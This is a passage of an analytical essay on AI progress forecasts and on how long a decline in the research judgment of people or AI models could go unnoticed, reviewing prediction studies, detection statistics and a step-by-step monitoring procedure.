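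Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave such a pace a probability below 4%. If a real acceleration of this size were certain to produce METR's result, but biases in the benchmarks or the baseline had a one-in-five chance of producing it without one, the result would raise a 4% probability only to about 17%. The forecasters were persuaded more than that, and all six authors now expect an AI system in 2027 that can match the best human AI researchers.

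New scores should soon help to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. If Anthropic's models keep improving by 29 points a year, they will score 3.5 points higher after three months, and 7 higher after six, than if they return to 15 points a year. If scores scatter around the trend by about 1.7 points, as they have on the public ECI since 2024, the difference should be fairly clear by spring 2027. Anthropic could see it as soon as it tests its new models, but the public will have to wait until the company releases them or lets somebody report their scores.

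## What these lags say about detecting drift in research judgment

Training compute leaves a public record that anyone can analyze years later. Research judgment usually leaves none, because people rarely write down which ideas they expect to work. The history of trend breaks nevertheless suggests an argument about how long a decline in judgment might go unnoticed:

1. People and AI models learn research judgment from the outcomes of past research.
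2. Which research pays off can change.
3. After such a change, judgment learned from older outcomes becomes less accurate.
4. Researchers took between several months and twelve years to recognize changes in public machine learning trends.
5. A fall in the accuracy of research judgment could therefore go unnoticed for a similar time.

None of the studies discussed below makes this full argument. Several support one or more of its first three premises, but none measures anyone's accuracy before and after a known trend break. The last step is an analogy that holds only if the two kinds of delay have similar causes.

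A trend break can also make judgment more accurate. After 2010, a researcher who had always favoured methods that improve with more computation would have been right more often than before. Whether judgment drifts depends on both what has changed and which lessons a person or model has learned.

### Do models' judgments go out of date?

The best evidence on the first three premises comes from AI models, because researchers can control which results a model learns from and test it on hundreds of ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two methods from the same conference paper had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool that searched older papers for related results.

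The test used 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea dated from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ended. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Other leading models did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. The models therefore needed examples of which ideas had won, not just access to the literature.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

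Wen and colleagues tested their system only on ideas from after its training, so they have no score on earlier ideas to compare with the 77%. Three later studies allow some comparison.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a small language model to predict which idea in a pair would score higher on a given benchmark. Their main test covers the same years as the training data. A second test uses results from 2024 onward in fields other than language processing.

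Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. The training set had 720,341 pairs of papers from 2024 or earlier, matched by field and date, and one test used 904 pairs from 2025.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to sort short research descriptions into four tiers by the standing of the journal that published the work. For management research, they trained one copy of a model on recent publications and another on publications from 2015 to 2020, then tested both on 120 articles that appeared after June 2025.

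| Study | What the model predicts | Accuracy with training data close to the test period | Accuracy with older training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Better of two AI methods | Not reported | 77.0% |
| Mule and colleagues | Higher benchmark score | 77.1% | 45.7% (other fields) |
| Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | More citations | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Tong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | More citations | 81.5% | 73.9% |
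| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | 58.3% | 46.7% |

Random guessing would score 25% in every row, because Gong and colleagues used four equally common tiers, and the other three studies showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right both times.

The largest drop, in the study by Mule and colleagues, is the hardest to interpret because the field and the period both changed. GPT-5's score also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%, though it was not trained on these pairs. So the later test was probably harder for any model, perhaps because it included pairs with almost equal results. The added difficulty could explain about half of the drop, and the rest could come from the new fields, the later dates or both.

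Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a model's background knowledge can matter as much as its fine-tuning examples. Both models in the table learned from the same citation data, but Qwen3-30B came out in July 2025 and Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024. Three smaller Qwen2.5 models also lost about seven or eight points, although the smallest improved.

Qwen3-30B might have seen some of the 2025 papers before its release. To check this, Tong and colleagues compared accuracy on papers from January to July (83.4%) with accuracy on papers from September to December (81.4%). The later period has only 194 pairs, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. The 2025 test also had its own rules for how much two papers' citations had to differ, so it may have been easier or harder than the main test.

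The study by Gong and colleagues is the most direct evidence that judgment can become outdated, since it gave both copies of the model the same test. But the older training set was a quarter smaller, and the 14-article gap between their scores is slightly less than two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The copy trained on older data put about 50% too many articles in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think journals' standards had risen while the signs of good work had stayed much the same.

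Wen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the same data helped an older model less. GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that its weaker reasoning and older knowledge both limited its improvement.

In these studies, some models lost about 7 to 12 points and others lost none, which makes the third premise plausible. The studies provide little evidence about how quickly human researchers' judgment goes out of date.

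### How many predictions it takes to notice

Suppose that a person or model has been right 70% of the time, and that accuracy suddenly falls to 60%. An analyst wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one, the number of scored predictions needed is approximately:

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

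The factor 1.645 sets the false alarm rate, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is 136, and the analyst should raise the alarm if about 86 or fewer of the predictions are right. The table shows how long it takes to make that many predictions.

| Accuracy falls from 70% to | Predictions needed | At 5 a week | At 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 534 | 107 weeks | 11 weeks |
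| 60% | 136 | 27 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| 50% | 35 | 7 weeks | Under 1 week |

The analyst then has to wait for the last outcomes. If each prediction concerns an experiment that takes three days, an analyst who collects fifty predictions a week would detect the fall to 60% in about three weeks. If the outcome is a paper's citations after two years, the same fall would take more than two years to detect, however many predictions the analyst collects each week.

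The calculation assumes that the old accuracy is known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from an earlier period, the test needs about 280 predictions from before the fall and 280 from after it.

A gradual decline takes much longer to detect. The 11.6-point gap that Gong and colleagues found for training data about five years older works out at 2.3 points a year. Suppose accuracy starts at 70% and falls at that rate, and the analyst compares the average since the start with 70%. Detection would take about 3.4 years at five predictions a week and 1.6 years at fifty. Making ten times as many predictions only about halves the wait, for the same reason that a changed slope in a trend series takes so long to detect.

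### Why drift could be harder to see than a trend break

Drift in research judgment is hard to detect partly because outcomes arrive late, and partly because researchers often disagree about whether an idea was good at all. Estimates of a system's training compute may also differ, but they are estimates of the same number.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. The final test uses 92 pairs with a clear difference in scores, on which the paper estimates agreement at 77%. But this selection removes the close calls, where good judgment might be most useful.

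Disagreement of this kind makes drift harder to detect. Suppose one proposal really is better and two researchers make independent mistakes. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. Scoring predictions against one researcher's judgments then makes a true fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% look like a fall from 65% to 57%. Detecting that fall takes 268 predictions instead of 136. With 53% agreement, it would take about 2,600.

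The best model in Baig and colleagues' test agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. If it began to guess at random, a test with 92 pairs would fail to detect the change almost four times in ten.

The same person's ratings can also vary. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is better evidence of this noise than of drift, despite its title. In the study, 63 scientists rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. A single scientist's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded ordinary variation.

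One way to avoid disputes about quality is to predict what other researchers will do. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models a field's literature up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas, and compared them with later papers. They repeated this 624 times across 52 topics. Such forecasts are numerous and have clear dates. Their serious weakness for detecting drift is that if a whole field is slow to notice a change, a forecaster who makes the same mistake will score well. Citations and journal tiers have the same problem.

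The hardest problem is that people seldom try the ideas they reject. Suppose a laboratory rejects 80 of the 100 ideas it considers each quarter, and then conditions change so that many more of the rejected ideas would work.

| | Pursued ideas that work | Rejected ideas that would have worked | Judgments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 86% |
| After the change | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 70% |

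The laboratory sees only the first column, which has not changed. Its judgment has become much worse, but it still succeeds with 70% of the ideas it pursues, so more predictions of the same kind would never reveal the problem. Someone compiling a compute series, by contrast, can go back and add systems that earlier researchers overlooked.

If AI systems choose more of the research, their preferences will also shape the record used to check them. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of more than 90,000 proposals, found that AI agents fell well short of the taste of human research communities, mainly because of what they proposed rather than what they read. Ideas that no person or model proposes will be missing from the record, including from its rejected proposals.

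### Why drift could be easier to see

However, a laboratory can collect data on its own judgment much faster than the field produced data on training compute. A team that runs many small experiments could score fifty predictions in a week, whereas the compute series gained only about three systems a year in the years after 2010.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of how quickly such data can accumulate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, all from research sessions between January and March 2026. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%.

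These figures do not show that the models have better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judging model had to guess how they would have turned out. But three months of ordinary work supplied almost as many cases as the 136 in the example above.

Predictions made before an experiment is run also avoid a problem with tests on old results, because the model can't have seen the outcome. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), some of the larger recent open models have memorized past outcomes, and a date in the question can trigger recall. A model tested on old results may therefore appear to predict an outcome that it is recalling.

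People may also notice that their judgment is out of date without measuring it. Leading speech researchers, for example, switched to deep learning years before anyone published the growth rate of training compute. But they could see the advantage of deep networks only because somebody had tried them on speech. A laboratory that rejects an approach and has no rival using it would get no such signal.

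Much of the delay in recognizing the compute break happened because nobody had collected the data, and drift in research judgment could go unnoticed for years for the same reason. But we can't use the trend lags to estimate how long detection would take for someone who does keep records. That depends on how many predictions they score, how soon the outcomes arrive, and whether they ever try the ideas they reject.

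### A monitoring procedure

The first step is for the person or model to write down, with a date and before each experiment starts, the idea, the result it is meant to achieve, and the probability that it will succeed. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues took 9.1 minutes on average to compare two ideas and explain their choice. At that pace, 136 predictions would take about 21 hours. An AI model could make them much faster. However, a log will always omit the many small choices that researchers make without writing them down.

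Accuracy can also fall because the questions have become harder. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some items in every round to show whether the raters have changed. In their study, ideas chosen by an AI system tuned to the first round of ratings scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. The repeated idea's score rose by more than that, so correcting for the change in ratings removed the apparent improvement, though the interval still included a real gain of up to 0.45 points.

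Repeated items are less useful for an AI model that nobody has retrained, because its answers will stay much the same whatever happens in the field. A better test is to have an older and a newer model predict the same new experiments. If both become less accurate, the questions have probably become harder, but if only the older one does, its knowledge is probably out of date. This takes extra computation and works only while the older model remains available.

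The second step is to set the scoring rule before results arrive. The rule should specify the benchmark, the method to beat, the smallest improvement that counts as success, and a deadline. Without a deadline, quick failures may enter the record before slow successes and make recent judgment look worse than it is. Analysts should therefore score each week's predictions only after all of them have reached their deadlines.

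If an AI model does the scoring, it should stay the same too. Li and colleagues used two judging models and reported their results separately, because the choice of judge affected the interpretation of the scores. They also found that one group of models made broader forecasts, which are easier to count as fulfilled. A fixed rule prevents people from changing the standard after they see the results, but it will miss ideas that turn out to be valuable for reasons the rule doesn't include. It can also become useless when most new methods pass the benchmark.

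The third step is to track both fast and slow outcomes. A small experiment may give an answer within days, but success at that scale may not last. Anthropic describes a project in which AI agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. A log of only small experiments would have recorded the project as a clear success, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

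Slow outcomes, such as later use by other teams or performance at full scale, show whether fast outcomes are still a good guide. To collect them, somebody has to maintain the log for years, often after the people who made the predictions have left. They also come too late to give an early warning. Even then, a paper's importance may not yet be clear, since some influential papers receive few citations at first, as Tong and colleagues point out.

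The fourth step, trying a random share of the rejected ideas, takes the most resources. In the example above, the share of rejected ideas that would have worked rose from 10% to 30%. Detecting that rise with the same error rates takes about 25 trials. A laboratory that rejected 80 ideas each quarter and tried one in ten of them would need a little over nine months.

The unpublished projects that Wen and colleagues used took researchers an average of 103.4 hours each. At that rate, 25 trials would take almost 2,600 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. AI agents may make the trials cheaper, since those in Anthropic's supervision project worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Smaller experiments would also be cheaper, but they would miss ideas that work only at a large scale.

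Researchers have to choose at random which rejected ideas to try. If they try the ones they find most promising, they learn only about ideas they nearly accepted. If they try one in ten, each result counts for ten rejected ideas in the estimate of their overall accuracy, so a few lucky results can change the estimate a lot. Even a good sample can only show that rejected ideas in general have started to work more often, and will usually miss a single brilliant idea among hundreds of poor ones.

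The last step is to set an alarm threshold in advance. To watch for a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, an analyst can use a running sum like the one described for trend series. Each wrong prediction adds 0.29 and each correct one subtracts 0.15. With a threshold of 4, a sudden fall would set off the alarm after about 140 predictions on average. False alarms would come about once every 2,500 to 3,000 predictions, or about once a year at fifty predictions a week.

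The analyst should also state the smallest fall the test can reliably detect, as *Reading or Remembering?* recommends for audits of AI forecasters. Otherwise, people may take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing has changed. The analyst should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. They could first check whether the questions or the scoring have changed, and only then retrain the model or reconsider old assumptions.

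A threshold gives little protection against slow drift if the team keeps updating its accuracy baseline. If accuracy falls 2.3 points a year, each year looks almost the same as the one before. A team that resets its baseline every January could therefore lose more than ten points in five years without an alarm. The original baseline should stay in the log even after a new one replaces it for everyday use.
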